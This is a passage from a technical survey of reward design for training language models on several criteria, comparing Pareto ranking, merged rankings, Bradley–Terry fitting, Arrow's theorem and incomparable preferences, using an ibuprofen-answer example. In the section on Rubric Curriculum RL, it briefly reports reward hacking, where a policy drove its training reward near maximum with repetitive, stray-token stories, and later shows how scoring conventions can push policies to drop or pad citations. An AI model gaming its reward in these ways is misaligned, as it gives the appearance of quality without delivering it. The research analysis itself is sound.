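POLPO, GPDPO, ParetoPO and POCA, which rank responses by dominance, each produce one policy per training run, and users can't adjust its balance between criteria afterwards. Dominance within a group also doesn't show that a policy is near the Pareto front, because even a poor policy writes some responses that none of its other attempts dominate. Li and colleagues prove, under assumptions about smoothness and step size, that ParetoPO's second stage settles at a point where no small change that helps every criterion would still produce a positive update. The theorem doesn't determine which such point training will reach. A family of policies lets users choose the balance, but Li and colleagues point out that maintaining many policies takes much more computation.

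## The case for ranking on each criterion and merging the rankings

Pareto ranking doesn't place either of answers A and B about ibuprofen above the other, because each is better on one criterion. Some researchers want an overall number for every response, as a weighted sum provides, but don't trust a judge's marks enough to add them up. A judge's 7 for clarity may not mean the same as its 7 for accuracy, but the judge may still correctly identify which of two answers is clearer and which is more accurate. These researchers therefore use the marks only to rank the responses on each criterion, then merge the rankings.

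A simple way to merge the rankings is to average each response's win rates across the criteria, counting a tie as half a win. On accuracy, A beats B and C, which tie with each other. On clarity, B beats A and C, and A beats C.

| Response | Win rate on accuracy | Win rate on clarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |

As with Pareto dominance, marking accuracy out of 50 would change nothing in this table, but merging the rankings also gives every response a number that GRPO can use. The advantages are +0.93 for A, +0.46 for B and −1.39 for C.

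If one response dominates another, its win rate is at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one, so its average win rate is also higher. Merging the rankings therefore keeps every ordering that Pareto ranking gives and orders most of the pairs that Pareto ranking leaves unordered.

### RLVR²

Hao Li and colleagues published RLVR² ("reinforcement learning with verifiable rubric-based ranking") in September 2026. According to Fan and colleagues, the method uses a judge's scores to compare every pair of responses on each criterion, and records a win, a tie or a loss. It then fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to the outcomes on each criterion, which gives every response a utility (the hidden score in the Bradley–Terry formula). A response's reward is the average of its utilities across the criteria.

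Separate scores are enough to rank responses, so the judge doesn't have to read two responses together. With eight responses and six criteria, RLVR² can therefore use the same 48 judgements as a weighted sum.

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model means finding the utilities that make the observed outcomes most likely. On accuracy there is no best value for A, because A never loses, so a higher utility always fits a little better. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which fits Bradley–Terry scores to comparisons between attempts by software-engineering agents, adds a penalty to the loss:

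(λ/2) × (s_1² + … + s_n²)

where s_i is the score of attempt i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This keeps every score finite. With λ = 1, and with a tie counted as half a win and half a loss, the three answers get these utilities:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.59 | 0 | 0.29 |
| B | −0.29 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| C | −0.29 | −0.59 | −0.44 |

The penalty and the treatment of ties were chosen for this example and are not part of Fan and colleagues' description of RLVR². The order is the same as with win rates, as it always is on a single criterion when every response is compared with every other.

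Bradley–Terry utilities are more useful than win rates when some comparisons are missing, because they give more credit for beating a strong response than a weak one. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* uses this property to reduce the number of comparisons. For a group of eight responses, it schedules five rounds of up to four comparisons each, as in a Swiss chess tournament, so it needs 20 comparisons instead of the 28 required to compare every pair. The same rule doesn't reduce the number of comparisons for a group of six.

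In three of the four settings in the independent test by Fan and colleagues, RLVR² ordered fewer whole groups correctly than raw scores did, though the test defined the correct order by counting satisfied criteria.

Discarding the size of the scores can cause mistakes when a criterion is pass or fail. Suppose a judge scores three such criteria, and a positive score means a pass. Response i gets 10, 9 and 9, so it passes all three. Response j gets −10, 10 and 10, so it fails the first. The merged ranking still puts response j first because it wins on two of the three criteria, even though both responses pass those two and the judge was only slightly more certain about j.

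Treating small differences as ties would correct this. But the designer would then have to decide what counts as a small difference on each criterion, which again relies on the size of the scores.

### Comparing on one criterion at a time

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues have a judge compare responses directly instead of deriving the order from scores. The judge reads two responses and one criterion and picks a winner. The reward of response i on criterion m is

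R_im = (number of other responses that i beats on criterion m) / (G − 1)

where G is the size of the group. The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, so the method needs no stronger model and no human labels. It relies on the idea that recognising a good story is easier than writing one.

To test that idea, Motwani and colleagues had Qwen3 models write several stories for a prompt, compare every pair and keep the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then compared the chosen stories with a fixed set. The chosen stories did better than single attempts even when the model picked from only two, and the advantage grew with the number of stories. It was also larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion one. This is evidence that the models can rank their own work, though they compared the stories as a whole, not on a single criterion.

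The judge must pick a winner even between equals. If it chose at random between B and C on accuracy, A and B would both score 0.75 half the time, and A would lead B by 0.75 to 0.5 the other half. Counting a tie as half a win gives the average of these two results without the noise.

When the responses in a group are compared with one another, their average win rate is always one half, whatever their quality. A flaw in the judge that favours all of them equally could raise the average reward under absolute scoring, but not under pairwise comparison. If only one response exploits the flaw, it will still win its comparisons, and training will reinforce it. Developers also have to measure progress in some other way, because the average reward stays the same while the policy improves.

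Comparing every pair of responses on every criterion takes more judgements than scoring each response separately. With eight responses and 13 criteria, each prompt needs 364 comparisons, compared with 104 separate scores. Motwani and colleagues suggest Swiss-style tournaments for larger groups.

### How much an overall verdict reveals about one criterion

Motwani and colleagues also argue that an overall verdict contains little information about any single criterion. Let Δ_m be the true gap between two responses on criterion m. A judge that considers only this criterion prefers the first response with probability

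p = sigmoid(β Δ_m)

where β measures how sensitive the judge is to a gap. A judge that gives an overall verdict weighs all K criteria together, and its probability is

p = sigmoid(β(α_m Δ_m + Z_m))

where α_m is the weight it gives to criterion m and Z_m is the weighted sum of the gaps on all the others. If criterion m is originality, Z_m contains the differences in plot, dialogue and everything else, which may cancel or reverse the difference in originality.

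Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity. For a verdict with two possible outcomes, the information about Δ_m is the square of the rate at which p changes with Δ_m, divided by p(1 − p). This gives

one criterion: β² p(1 − p)

overall verdict: β² α_m² p(1 − p)

The factor α_m² appears because a change in Δ_m affects the overall verdict only α_m times as strongly, and the formula squares that effect. The two values of p can differ, but if both are close to one half, the ratio is about α_m². With six equally weighted criteria, an overall verdict therefore contains about 1/36 as much information about each criterion as a verdict on that criterion alone.

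The factor of 36 overstates the practical advantage, because judging the six criteria separately takes six calls, while a single overall verdict gives some information about all of them. Six independent overall verdicts would give 6/36, or one sixth, as much information about each criterion as a single verdict on that criterion alone.

Asking about each criterion separately loses its advantage if the aim is to estimate the average gap across the six criteria. Under the same assumptions, six independent overall verdicts estimate that average just as precisely as six verdicts on separate criteria. This matters because the method adds the win rates together, so the policy receives only one number per response. Separate questions may still help in practice, because a judge asked the same question six times would probably repeat its mistakes.

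### Adding criteria during training

*Rubric Curriculum RL* begins training with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight in the reward, and the earlier ones share the other half. For creative writing, the first criterion is whether the story follows the prompt. Plot and character come next, and originality comes last.

Motwani and colleagues switch to a new criterion every 100 steps. They chose this interval after training policies on a single criterion for 200 steps. The policies kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell. Switching is meant to end training on each criterion before overall quality starts to fall.

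The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B with and without comparisons, and with and without introducing criteria gradually. For each trained model, the table gives the percentage of FictionBench comparisons it won against the untrained model, its rubric score out of 100 on Creative Writing V3, and its improvement on HealthBench. GPT-5.2 judged both writing tests.

| Training | FictionBench wins | Creative Writing rubric score | HealthBench improvement |
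|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | – | 45.4 | – |
| absolute scores, whole rubric from the start | 57.5 | 48.5 | 8.26% |
| comparisons, whole rubric from the start | 69.6 | 47.6 | not reported |
| absolute scores, criteria added gradually | 55.7 | 49.8 | 13.40% |
| comparisons, criteria added gradually | 73.9 | 50.1 | 14.60% |

On FictionBench, nearly all the gain comes from comparisons, which add 12.1 points without the gradual introduction of criteria and 18.2 points with it. But FictionBench itself compares stories in pairs. When GPT-5.2 instead scored stories against a rubric, comparisons lowered the result by 0.9 points in one case and raised it by 0.3 in the other. Using the same rubric, Claude Opus 4.5 scored the full method at 40.0 and the untrained model at 40.8, even though it chose the trained model's stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons.

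Human readers also preferred the trained model's stories. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs and chose the trained model's story over the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. They didn't compare the trained model with one trained on absolute scores, so the study supports the method as a whole but doesn't show that training on pairwise comparisons caused the improvement.

On HealthBench, comparisons improve on absolute scores with gradually introduced criteria by only 1.2 points, and by 1.5 points on a subset of criteria that several medical professionals had checked. Motwani and colleagues think this is because health criteria are easier to verify. A judge can reliably score whether a response lists a treatment's side effects without seeing a second response. Comparisons help more with subjective questions, such as whether a story has a clear plot. If this explanation is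 right, merged rankings help least on questions like the one about ibuprofen.

None of these runs isolates the effect that the Fisher-information argument predicts. Isolating it would require two comparison-based runs with the same schedule, one with a verdict on each criterion and the other with an overall verdict on the same criteria.

Training on absolute scores with a fixed rubric showed signs of reward hacking. The training reward rose almost to its maximum while the win rate on FictionBench stopped improving, and some stories contained stray non-English tokens. A score for repeated phrases rose from 11.51 before training to 13.58, whereas the full method lowered it to 7.52. The full method's gains depended on model size. Trained models beat their untrained versions in 54.6% of comparisons at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion, as one would expect when the same model has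 to serve as the judge.

### When a third response changes the verdict

With win rates, the order of two responses can depend on which others the policy sampled. If the group contains only A, which is more accurate, and B, which is clearer, both average 0.5 and GRPO has nothing to learn from. Adding C, which is worse than both, puts A ahead, because A beats C on both criteria while B beats it on clarity but ties with it on accuracy.

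A different weak answer can have the opposite effect. One example is D, the answer with 2 for accuracy and 6 for clarity that reversed the order of A and B when the marks were normalised. B beats D on both criteria, while A beats D on accuracy and ties with it on clarity. The last column of the table gives the share of the total weight that accuracy needs for A to come out ahead.

| Responses in the group | A's average | B's average | Weight on accuracy above which A leads |
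|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A, B and C | 0.75 | 0.625 | 40% |
| A, B and D | 0.625 | 0.75 | 60% |
| A, B, C and D | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |

The policy should learn to avoid both C and D, yet they determine which of the two good answers it learns to prefer. Repeated samples make the effect stronger. In a group of eight made up of A, B and six copies of C, A leads B by 0.93 to 0.71.

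Unlike normalised marks, ranks limit how much one extreme response can distort the result. Response D has the same effect whether its mark for accuracy is 2 or 6, because it comes last either way.

Fitting Bradley–Terry utilities doesn't remove the dependence on the group. In the earlier example, A leads B by 0.29 to 0.15, but without C both would have a utility of 0. Dominance avoids the problem but leaves A and B unordered. The difficulty is general to methods that merge rankings, and Arrow's theorem, explained in the next section, makes it precise.

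### Whether merged rankings avoid a common unit

Merging rankings removes the need to decide how many points of clarity make up for a point of accuracy. But averaging the win rates still trades the criteria off against each other, because it counts a win on one criterion the same as a win on any other.

This unit ignores how large a lead is. In the ibuprofen example, A's one-point lead over B in accuracy and B's three-point lead in clarity each count as one win. This would be true even if A led because it warned against a dangerous combination of medicines and B led because it had a better heading.

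A designer who thinks that accuracy matters more can give it more weight, but the weight only sets how much a win on accuracy counts relative to a win on another criterion. The same weight can also give different results in different groups of answers. In the table above, with 55% of the weight on accuracy, A comes first when the third answer is C, but B comes first when it is D.

The exchange rate between criteria can be arbitrary, as it is in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. When all 13 criteria are in use, the newest has a weight of 1/2 and each of the others 1/24. A win on originality therefore counts as much as 12 wins on following the prompt, simply because originality was added last. Motwani and colleagues tried three random orders, and the trained models won between 73.9% and 81.0% of comparisons on FictionBench, but their win rate against the untrained model on Creative Writing V3 ranged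 from 51.4% to 72.1%. Giving all the criteria in use equal weight instead lowered the FictionBench result only from 73.9% to 72.1%, so the half-weight rule seems to matter little.

Their proof that win rates can improve a policy also depends on a common measure. It assumes that every response has a single true quality Q. If a judge picks the better of two responses with probability q, choosing its winner instead of a random one raises the expected quality by

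(difference in Q) × (q − 1/2)

For example, if the responses differ by 0.2 and the judge is right 80% of the time, the gain is 0.06. Motwani and colleagues average this gain over pairs of responses and prove that, for a small update in an idealised form of reinforcement learning, the policy's expected quality rises in proportion to this average. With several criteria, the improvement is proportional to the weighted sum of the gains from judging on each one.

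A judge could rank clarity perfectly and still contribute a negative gain if the clearer answers tended to be less accurate and Q depended mostly on accuracy. Ranking correctly on each criterion therefore does not guarantee improvement. Someone still has to decide how accuracy and clarity contribute to Q, and the proof assumes that decision has already been made.

Merging the rankings with a formula outside the judge at least lets a developer see which answer won on accuracy, which won on clarity and how much weight each win received. The developer can then change those weights without rerunning the comparisons. *Open Rubric System* (2026) follows a similar principle, using pairwise comparisons under adaptive rubrics and combining the preferences in a separate step.

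## Whether the criteria can be traded off

Weighted sums and merged rankings put answers A and B in order, while Pareto ranking leaves them unordered. The right treatment depends partly on why the two answers are hard to compare, and there are three possible reasons.

One possibility is that accuracy and clarity share no unit. People may still be able to rank answers A and B, because a doctor may be sure that one is better without being able to say by how much. A stronger claim is that neither answer is better and they aren't equally good, so no ranking exists. The third possibility is that a ranking exists but nobody knows it.

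Philosophers have used "incommensurable" for both of the first two claims, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, says the word covers "a jumble of loosely related ideas". We can keep the claims apart by calling criteria "incommensurable" when they share no unit, and two responses "unrankable" when neither is better and they aren't equally good.

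Pareto ranking doesn't test whether criteria can be traded off, and it can leave a pair unordered even when the choice is easy. An answer that scores 10 for accuracy and 8 for clarity doesn't dominate one that scores 2 and 9, but anyone asking about medicines would choose the first. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives the extreme example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better in some respect, so a Pareto algorithm would keep both.

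### The small-improvement test

Philosophers have a test for telling unrankable options from equal ones. In Joseph Raz's example, a person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one. Raz thinks it would not. The argument has this form:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
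2. A+, a slightly improved A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good either.

The ibuprofen answers can pass this test if the designer isn't sure of the exchange rate. A leads B by one point of accuracy and trails by three points of clarity. Suppose the designer says only that a point of accuracy is worth between 1.5 and 4 points of clarity. Rates above 3 favour A, and rates below 3 favour B. Raising A's clarity from 6 to 7 clearly improves A, but it still trails by two points, so rates below 2 still favour B. At 8, A trails by one point, and every rate in the range puts it ahead of B. A range of rates therefore orders more pairs than Pareto dominance and fewer than a weighted sum.

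A single score can't reproduce this pattern, because if A and B have the same score, any increase in A's score puts A ahead of B.

Developers could look for the pattern in raters' choices. Suppose raters choose A over B half the time and A+ over A 90% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model gives A and B equal scores, puts A+ about 2.2 higher, and predicts that A+ will also beat B 90% of the time. If A+ beats B only 55% of the time, one score per response doesn't fit these raters' choices. This wouldn't prove that A and B are unrankable, because A+ and A may differ by one sentence, and raters may find that comparison easier.

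Philosophers dispute the test for a related reason. *The small improvement argument* (2008) holds that the test can't distinguish unrankable options from vagueness in the word "better". "Bald" has borderline cases that counting hairs won't settle, and "better" may have them too. Other philosophers think one option is better but we don't know which, which would make the first premise false. Chang argues that options can also be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

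A designer doesn't have to settle this dispute, but the views have different practical consequences. If the ranking exists but is unknown, more raters or better-informed ones may reveal it. If there is no ranking, or "better" is too vague to supply one, more labels will only measure the raters' hesitation more precisely, and someone has to choose a rate for trading one criterion against another or leave the pair unordered.

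### Arrow's theorem with criteria as voters

Converting marks to rankings looks like a way to avoid choosing a rate, but a theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 limits what any such method can do. Arrow asked how to combine several people's rankings of some options into one. The same mathematics applies if each criterion is a voter and the responses are the options. In these terms, the conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists are:

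- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works whatever rankings the criteria give.
- **Social ordering:** the result is always a complete ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** a response that is better on every criterion ranks higher.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of two responses depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single criterion gets its way every time it prefers one response to another.

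With three or more responses and at least two criteria, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting across criteria fails because it can produce a cycle. Suppose the order of three responses, from best to worst, is XYZ on accuracy, YZX on clarity and ZXY on citation quality. Then X beats Y on two of the three criteria, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two.

A short argument shows why other rules fail too when there are two criteria. Suppose A is better than B on accuracy and B is better than A on clarity. Independence requires the same verdict every time this happens, whatever other responses there are. Suppose the verdict is a tie, and add a third answer, T:

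| Case | Accuracy, best first | Clarity, best first | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, T | B, T, A | B is above T on both criteria and A ties with B, so A ranks above T |
| 2 | A, T, B | T, B, A | T is above B on both criteria and A ties with B, so T ranks above A |

In both cases A beats T on accuracy and T beats A on clarity, so independence requires the same verdict on A and T. Calling A and B a tie leads to opposite verdicts, so the rule can't do that. It must follow one criterion, say accuracy. In case 1, A then ranks above B and B above T, so accuracy also decides between A and T. Repeating the argument for the remaining pairs shows that accuracy decides every conflict, which violates non-dictatorship.

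Each way of scoring responses gives up something different:

| Method | What it gives up | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| weighted sum | the restriction to rankings | the marks need a common scale |
| Pareto ranking | a complete order | A and B stay unordered |
| merged rankings | independence | a third response can change which of A and B leads |
| strict priority order | non-dictatorship | the top criterion decides unless it is tied |
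| overall pairwise verdict | any fixed rule for combining criteria | the judge makes the trade-off, and verdicts may form a cycle |

The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted sum, because a weighted sum uses the size of each mark. With fixed weights and scales, a third response can't affect the order of A and B. The objection to weighted sums still holds, since changing the units swapped A and B.

Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he thought adding one person's utility to another's made no sense. Criteria aren't people, so a designer can decide what a point of accuracy should be worth without measuring anyone's utility. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, likewise suggests that the theorem depends on constraints that may not apply to AI systems, namely the impossibility of comparing people's preferences and the need to give voters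 no reason to lie. The second isn't one of the five conditions above.

A strict priority order is also easier to defend for criteria than for people, because a criterion can't be wronged by being ignored. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proposes such an order for shutdown instructions, in which obeying comes first and no amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying. The method works well when the top criterion is pass/fail, because many responses will pass and the lower criteria can then separate them. If the top criterion were accuracy scored out of 100, ties would be rare and a lower criterion such as clarity would hardly ever affect the ranking.

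A judge giving overall verdicts can weigh the size of each lead, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But a judge that only counts the criteria won would produce the cycle above. A Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of those three verdicts would give X, Y and Z the same score, even though the judge never called any pair equal. Treating the verdicts as probabilities doesn't fully resolve a cycle either. Eckersley proves that if n requirements form a cycle, any consistent set of probabilities gives at least one of them a 1/n or greater chance of failing, which is at least one in three for X, Y and Z.

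### When every annotator agrees

Training on pairwise choices can break weak Pareto, which looks like the safest of Arrow's conditions. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern et al., 2024) shows that Bradley–Terry learning can violate a preference shared by all annotators.

In an invented example, four responses differ in accuracy and length, and every annotator compares every pair. When two responses differ in length, 80% of annotators choose the longer one and 20% choose the shorter one, regardless of accuracy. All annotators choose the more accurate response when the lengths are equal.

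| Response | Accuracy | Length in words | Learned score, relative to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 7 | 100 | 0 |
| Q | 8 | 100 | −0.18 |
| R | 5 | 200 | 0.54 |
| S | 7 | 1,000 | 1.59 |

Everyone prefers Q to P. The reward model scores a response by a weighted sum of accuracy and length, with both weights learned using the Bradley–Terry loss. The best-fitting weights are about +0.18 per hundred words and −0.18 per point of accuracy, so P scores higher than Q.

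The negative weight comes from R. It beats P and Q 80% of the time with only 100 extra words, while S beats them equally often with 900 extra words. A fixed value per word can't fit both results, and R is also inaccurate, so the model fits the data better if inaccuracy raises the score. If each response had its own score, Q would rank above P, because Bradley–Terry scores follow the number of wins when every pair is compared equally often. The problem arises because the same two weights have to fit every pair. Large reward models are far more flexible, but they also use shared parameters to score new responses.

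The result carries over to criteria if a developer treats each criterion as an annotator, collects a verdict on each one and trains a single reward model on all the verdicts. The model could then rank a response above one that dominates it. The result carries over less well to ordinary preference data, where each verdict already combines the criteria. RLVR² avoids the problem because it fits each criterion separately. Any weighted sum of the marks also avoids it if every weight is positive.

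Agreement between annotators also differs from agreement between criteria. Annotators who all prefer Q have taken everything they care about into account, but a response that scores highest on every criterion in a rubric may still be worse because of something the rubric leaves out.

### What forced choices leave out

In most preference datasets, raters can't say that two responses are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues object that requiring raters to always pick one answer assumes a best choice always exists. They prove that when a person has to choose between options she can't compare, her choices will look irrational in the data a system learns from, since she may pick A one day and B another.

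This matters when an AI system can either act on its own or let a person decide. If the person is fully rational, the system always leaves her in control. If she makes mistakes, it may not, unless it also models its own uncertainty about what she wants. A forced choice could therefore make the system less willing to defer to someone who was torn rather than mistaken.

Letting raters express doubt doesn't help if the reward model treats it as the wrong kind of doubt. According to Eckersley, systems that allow raters to express doubt usually treat it as meaning either that the rater doesn't know which option is better or that the two are about equally good. He adds a third possibility, that the rater is "torn" between objectives that can't be traded off.

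Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace the problem to the reward function. Giving every outcome one number assumes that people have complete preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes a person prefers one or is indifferent. They conclude that learning rewards from people is unsuitable outside narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on a common scale. The alternatives they list include rewards with several components and rewards that are ranges instead of single numbers.

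Wang makes a similar argument about AI agents. A weighted sum presupposes complete preferences, so an agent that maximises one can never identify a choice as hard. Pareto methods don't help, because they keep both unrankable and equally good options without distinguishing them. Wang's example is a self-driving car that chooses its path by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and other terms. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios until the car drives reliably, and nobody claims the result is a defensible judgement about how to distribute risk.

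The objection is right that binary labels can't show why A and B each win half the time. The two may be equally good, unrankable or hard to judge, or half the raters may firmly prefer A and the other half B. Asking the same raters again would identify firm disagreement, since those raters would repeat their choices, but it wouldn't separate the other three cases. However, the argument is conceptual and doesn't establish how often people rating a chatbot's answers find them unrankable. Someone comparing two explanations of ibuprofen, for example, may be willing to trade a little clarity for accuracy.

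### A policy still has to answer

Defenders of explicit weights can reply that the user who asked about ibuprofen will still get some answer. If training never compares A with B, something else determines the balance between answers like them, such as the model's habits from before training or, as may have happened with POLPO on MathIF, the comparisons that were available. On this view, a designer who declines to set an exchange rate still ends up with one, and it would be better to state it where others can dispute it.

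Eckersley's own discussion supports this reply. He says the largest difficulty with partial orders is knowing how to act, and lists options such as doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random or looking harder for a clearly better action. He admits that none is ideal.

Wang describes a case in which people made the trade-off openly. Researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers, each setting how far an organ should travel to reach a sicker patient. Each rule ranks all the patients whenever a liver becomes available. The researchers recorded deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and how ill the recipients were. They then used Pareto dominance to discard the worse rules and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

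The reply shows that every policy strikes some balance, but not that A or B is better. If the two are unrankable, producing either is acceptable, and a reward that pushes the policy towards one of them adds a preference that nobody holds. Stating a weight of 0.62 lets others dispute the trade-off, but suggests a precision that the designer may not have. A range of rates would reflect the designer's uncertainty better, and it could still rank any pair whose order is the same at every rate in the range.

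Writing an answer also differs from choosing a career because the options aren't fixed. The policy can learn to write an answer as accurate as A and as clear as B, which would dominate both. Leaving A and B unordered does little harm while the policy can still learn to write such answers. It does more harm when improving on one criterion means doing worse on another, as can happen with completeness and brevity.

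### Learning the trade-off from raters

Some researchers try to learn from preferences without fixing one exchange rate in advance. Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, state the weights as part of each question. A teacher sees two stretches of behaviour and a set of weights on the objectives, and says which is better under those weights. The reward model predicts a separate reward for each objective, and the chance that the first option wins is

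P(first beats second | w) = sigmoid(w_1 d_1 + … + w_K d_K)

where w_k is the stated weight on objective k and d_k is the first option's lead on it.

Varying the weights lets the model recover the lead on each criterion. A leads B by 1 on accuracy and trails by 3 on clarity. With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on clarity, A's weighted lead is 0.2 and it should win 55% of the time. With equal weights, its lead is −1 and it should win 27% of the time. A developer could solve for both leads from the weights and these two percentages alone. With only one set of weights, many pairs of leads would fit the percentage equally well.

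The method then trains a policy that takes the weights as input, so a user can choose the balance later. In energy management and highway driving, Mu and colleagues report better results than from a policy trained on the true rewards. But each question specifies the weights, so the answers don't reveal which weights a person holds, and a teacher who doesn't know what it means to give accuracy 80% of the weight can't answer reliably. The method also assumes a complete ranking for each set of weights, and it gives equally good options and ambiguous cases the same label, 0.5.

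*LEMUR*, by Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), learns from several teachers who each balance the objectives differently. It trains a separate reward model on each teacher's binary labels. For example, ordinary operators could judge whether a robot placed an object correctly, while experts judge the stability of its grip. The questions vary the weights slightly around each teacher's own balance, because labels at a single balance reveal only one combination of the objectives.

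LEMUR then trains a set of policies with different weights on the teachers, and each person picks the policy that suits them. Adikari and colleagues don't learn these weights from feedback, so the method can estimate what each teacher wants but not how much weight each teacher's wishes should get. Even equal weights wouldn't guarantee equal influence, because the size of a Bradley–Terry score depends on how consistently a teacher chooses. In tests on simulated movement and a robot closing a drawer, LEMUR came closer than the other methods to policies trained on the true rewards.

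Neither method lets a rater decline to make a trade-off. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, add that possibility. Their raters choose one of four labels: the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or they are incomparable. Each label gets a score, and its probability is e raised to its score, divided by the sum over all four labels. If d_k is the first option's lead on objective k and there are K objectives, the scores are

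first better: (d_1 + … + d_K) / 2

second better: −(d_1 + … + d_K) / 2

equivalent: α

incomparable: γ√K · std(d_1, …, d_K) + β

where std is the standard deviation and α, β and γ describe how readily the rater uses the last two labels. The incomparable label becomes more likely as the leads diverge. Treat the ibuprofen marks as the rater's true values, and set α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. For A against B, the model predicts "incomparable" 46% of the time, "B is better" 31%, "equivalent" 19% and "A is better" 4%. For A against C, where A leads by one point on both criteria, "A is better" is the most likely label at 47%.

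Drago and colleagues prove that, with linear utilities and sufficiently varied comparisons, ideal data with the four labels would still determine the sum of the objectives for every option. A developer could train on that sum and again get a complete ranking in which B beats A. The sum can be recovered because the model assumes that raters base any preference they express on it.

If there are two objectives, a developer can recover both from the labels, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. A developer cannot recover three or more individual objectives, because the label probabilities depend only on the sum and spread of the leads. For example, leads of (2, −1, −1) and (1, 1, −2) both add up to 0 and have the same spread. The model therefore predicts the same label probabilities for both, even though the first option wins on one objective in the first case and on two in the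 second.

Policies trained on the recovered rewards have similar limits. With two objectives, maximising a weighted sum of these rewards with positive weights always gives a policy that is Pareto-optimal for the true objectives, though such policies may not cover the whole Pareto front. With three, the exact guarantee holds only when the weights are close to equal, and Drago and colleagues say that their guarantees become vacuous beyond three. A rubric like those in PointRubric has six criteria, which is too many for the model to meet all of its intended requirements. One of these requirements is that a rater should be more likely to prefer a response that leads on every criterion than to call the pair incomparable.

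Training is also harder. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the basic behaviour they want can have a loss that is convex in the leads, so an optimiser may stop at a poor solution. Their bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable labels and doesn't shrink as the data set grows. They give a procedure that finds the best solution when there are two objectives.

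A rater may also choose "incomparable" because the question is ambiguous or the responses leave out something important. Drago and colleagues set these cases aside and assume the label always reflects a conflict between objectives. A developer who offered this label to people rating answers about ibuprofen would have to ask why they chose it, since the developer would need more information if a fact were missing but would have to decide on the trade-off if the objectives really conflicted.

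## When a criterion applies to only some responses

So far we have compared answers A and B only on accuracy and clarity, because B has no citations to judge. If citation quality also counts, even a designer who is willing to add up scores must decide what value to give B's missing score, and that choice can determine which answer wins.

Answer A has 8 for accuracy, 6 for clarity and 4 for citation quality. Answer B has 7 for accuracy and 9 for clarity, but no mark for citation quality. Answer C has 7, 5 and 3. If the missing mark counts as zero, the sums are 18 for A, 16 for B and 15 for C, so A ranks first. If each answer gets the average of the marks it has, the averages are 6, 8 and 5, so B ranks first. GRPO gives A an advantage of +1.34 and B an advantage of −0.27 when it uses the sums, and these two values swap when it uses the averages.

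### What each convention rewards

The convention for missing marks also determines when citing a source raises a response's score. The table adds a third convention, under which a response with nothing to judge gets full marks.

| Missing mark | A | B | C | B gains from adding citations if they score above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| counts as 0 (sum) | 18 | 16 | 15 | 0 |
| left out (average) | 6 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
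| counts as 10 (sum) | 18 | 26 | 15 | 10, so never |

When a missing mark counts as zero, adding any citation with a positive mark raises a response's sum. Adding citations as weak as C's would raise B's sum to 19 and put it ahead of A. Training would therefore favour citations even in answers that don't need them.

Averaging only the criteria that apply is equivalent to filling the gap with the response's own average on its other criteria, so it is less neutral than it looks. B averages 8 on accuracy and clarity, so adding citations that score 7 would lower its average, even though they would be the best in the group. Deleting citations would raise A's average from 6 to 7 and C's from 5 to 6. The policy learns to leave out whatever it does less well than the rest, and as its answers improve in other ways, citations need a higher score to avoid lowering the average.

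If a response without citations gets full marks on the citation criterion, including citations can never raise a response's score. Deleting its citations would raise A's score from 18 to 24. A designer could choose an intermediate value, such as 5, but would then be deciding that citations are worth including only if they score above 5.

Pareto ranking also requires a decision about B's missing citation mark. B dominates C if only accuracy and clarity are compared, but if the missing mark counts as zero, C is better on citations and the two are incomparable. Merging rankings requires the same decision. If a designer averages each answer's win rates over the criteria that apply to it, A leads B by 0.83 to 0.63. This reverses the result of averaging the marks, because A now gets a full win for citing better than C. If the designer instead ranks B first on citations, B leads A by 0.75 to 0.67.

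### How judges treat absence

When a judge answers yes or no, the score for a response to which a criterion doesn't apply often depends on how the criterion is worded. The judge's instructions in *CoCA* (2026) give the example response "Apples are red", which satisfies "Avoids mentioning strawberries" because it doesn't mention them, but fails "Mentions oranges".

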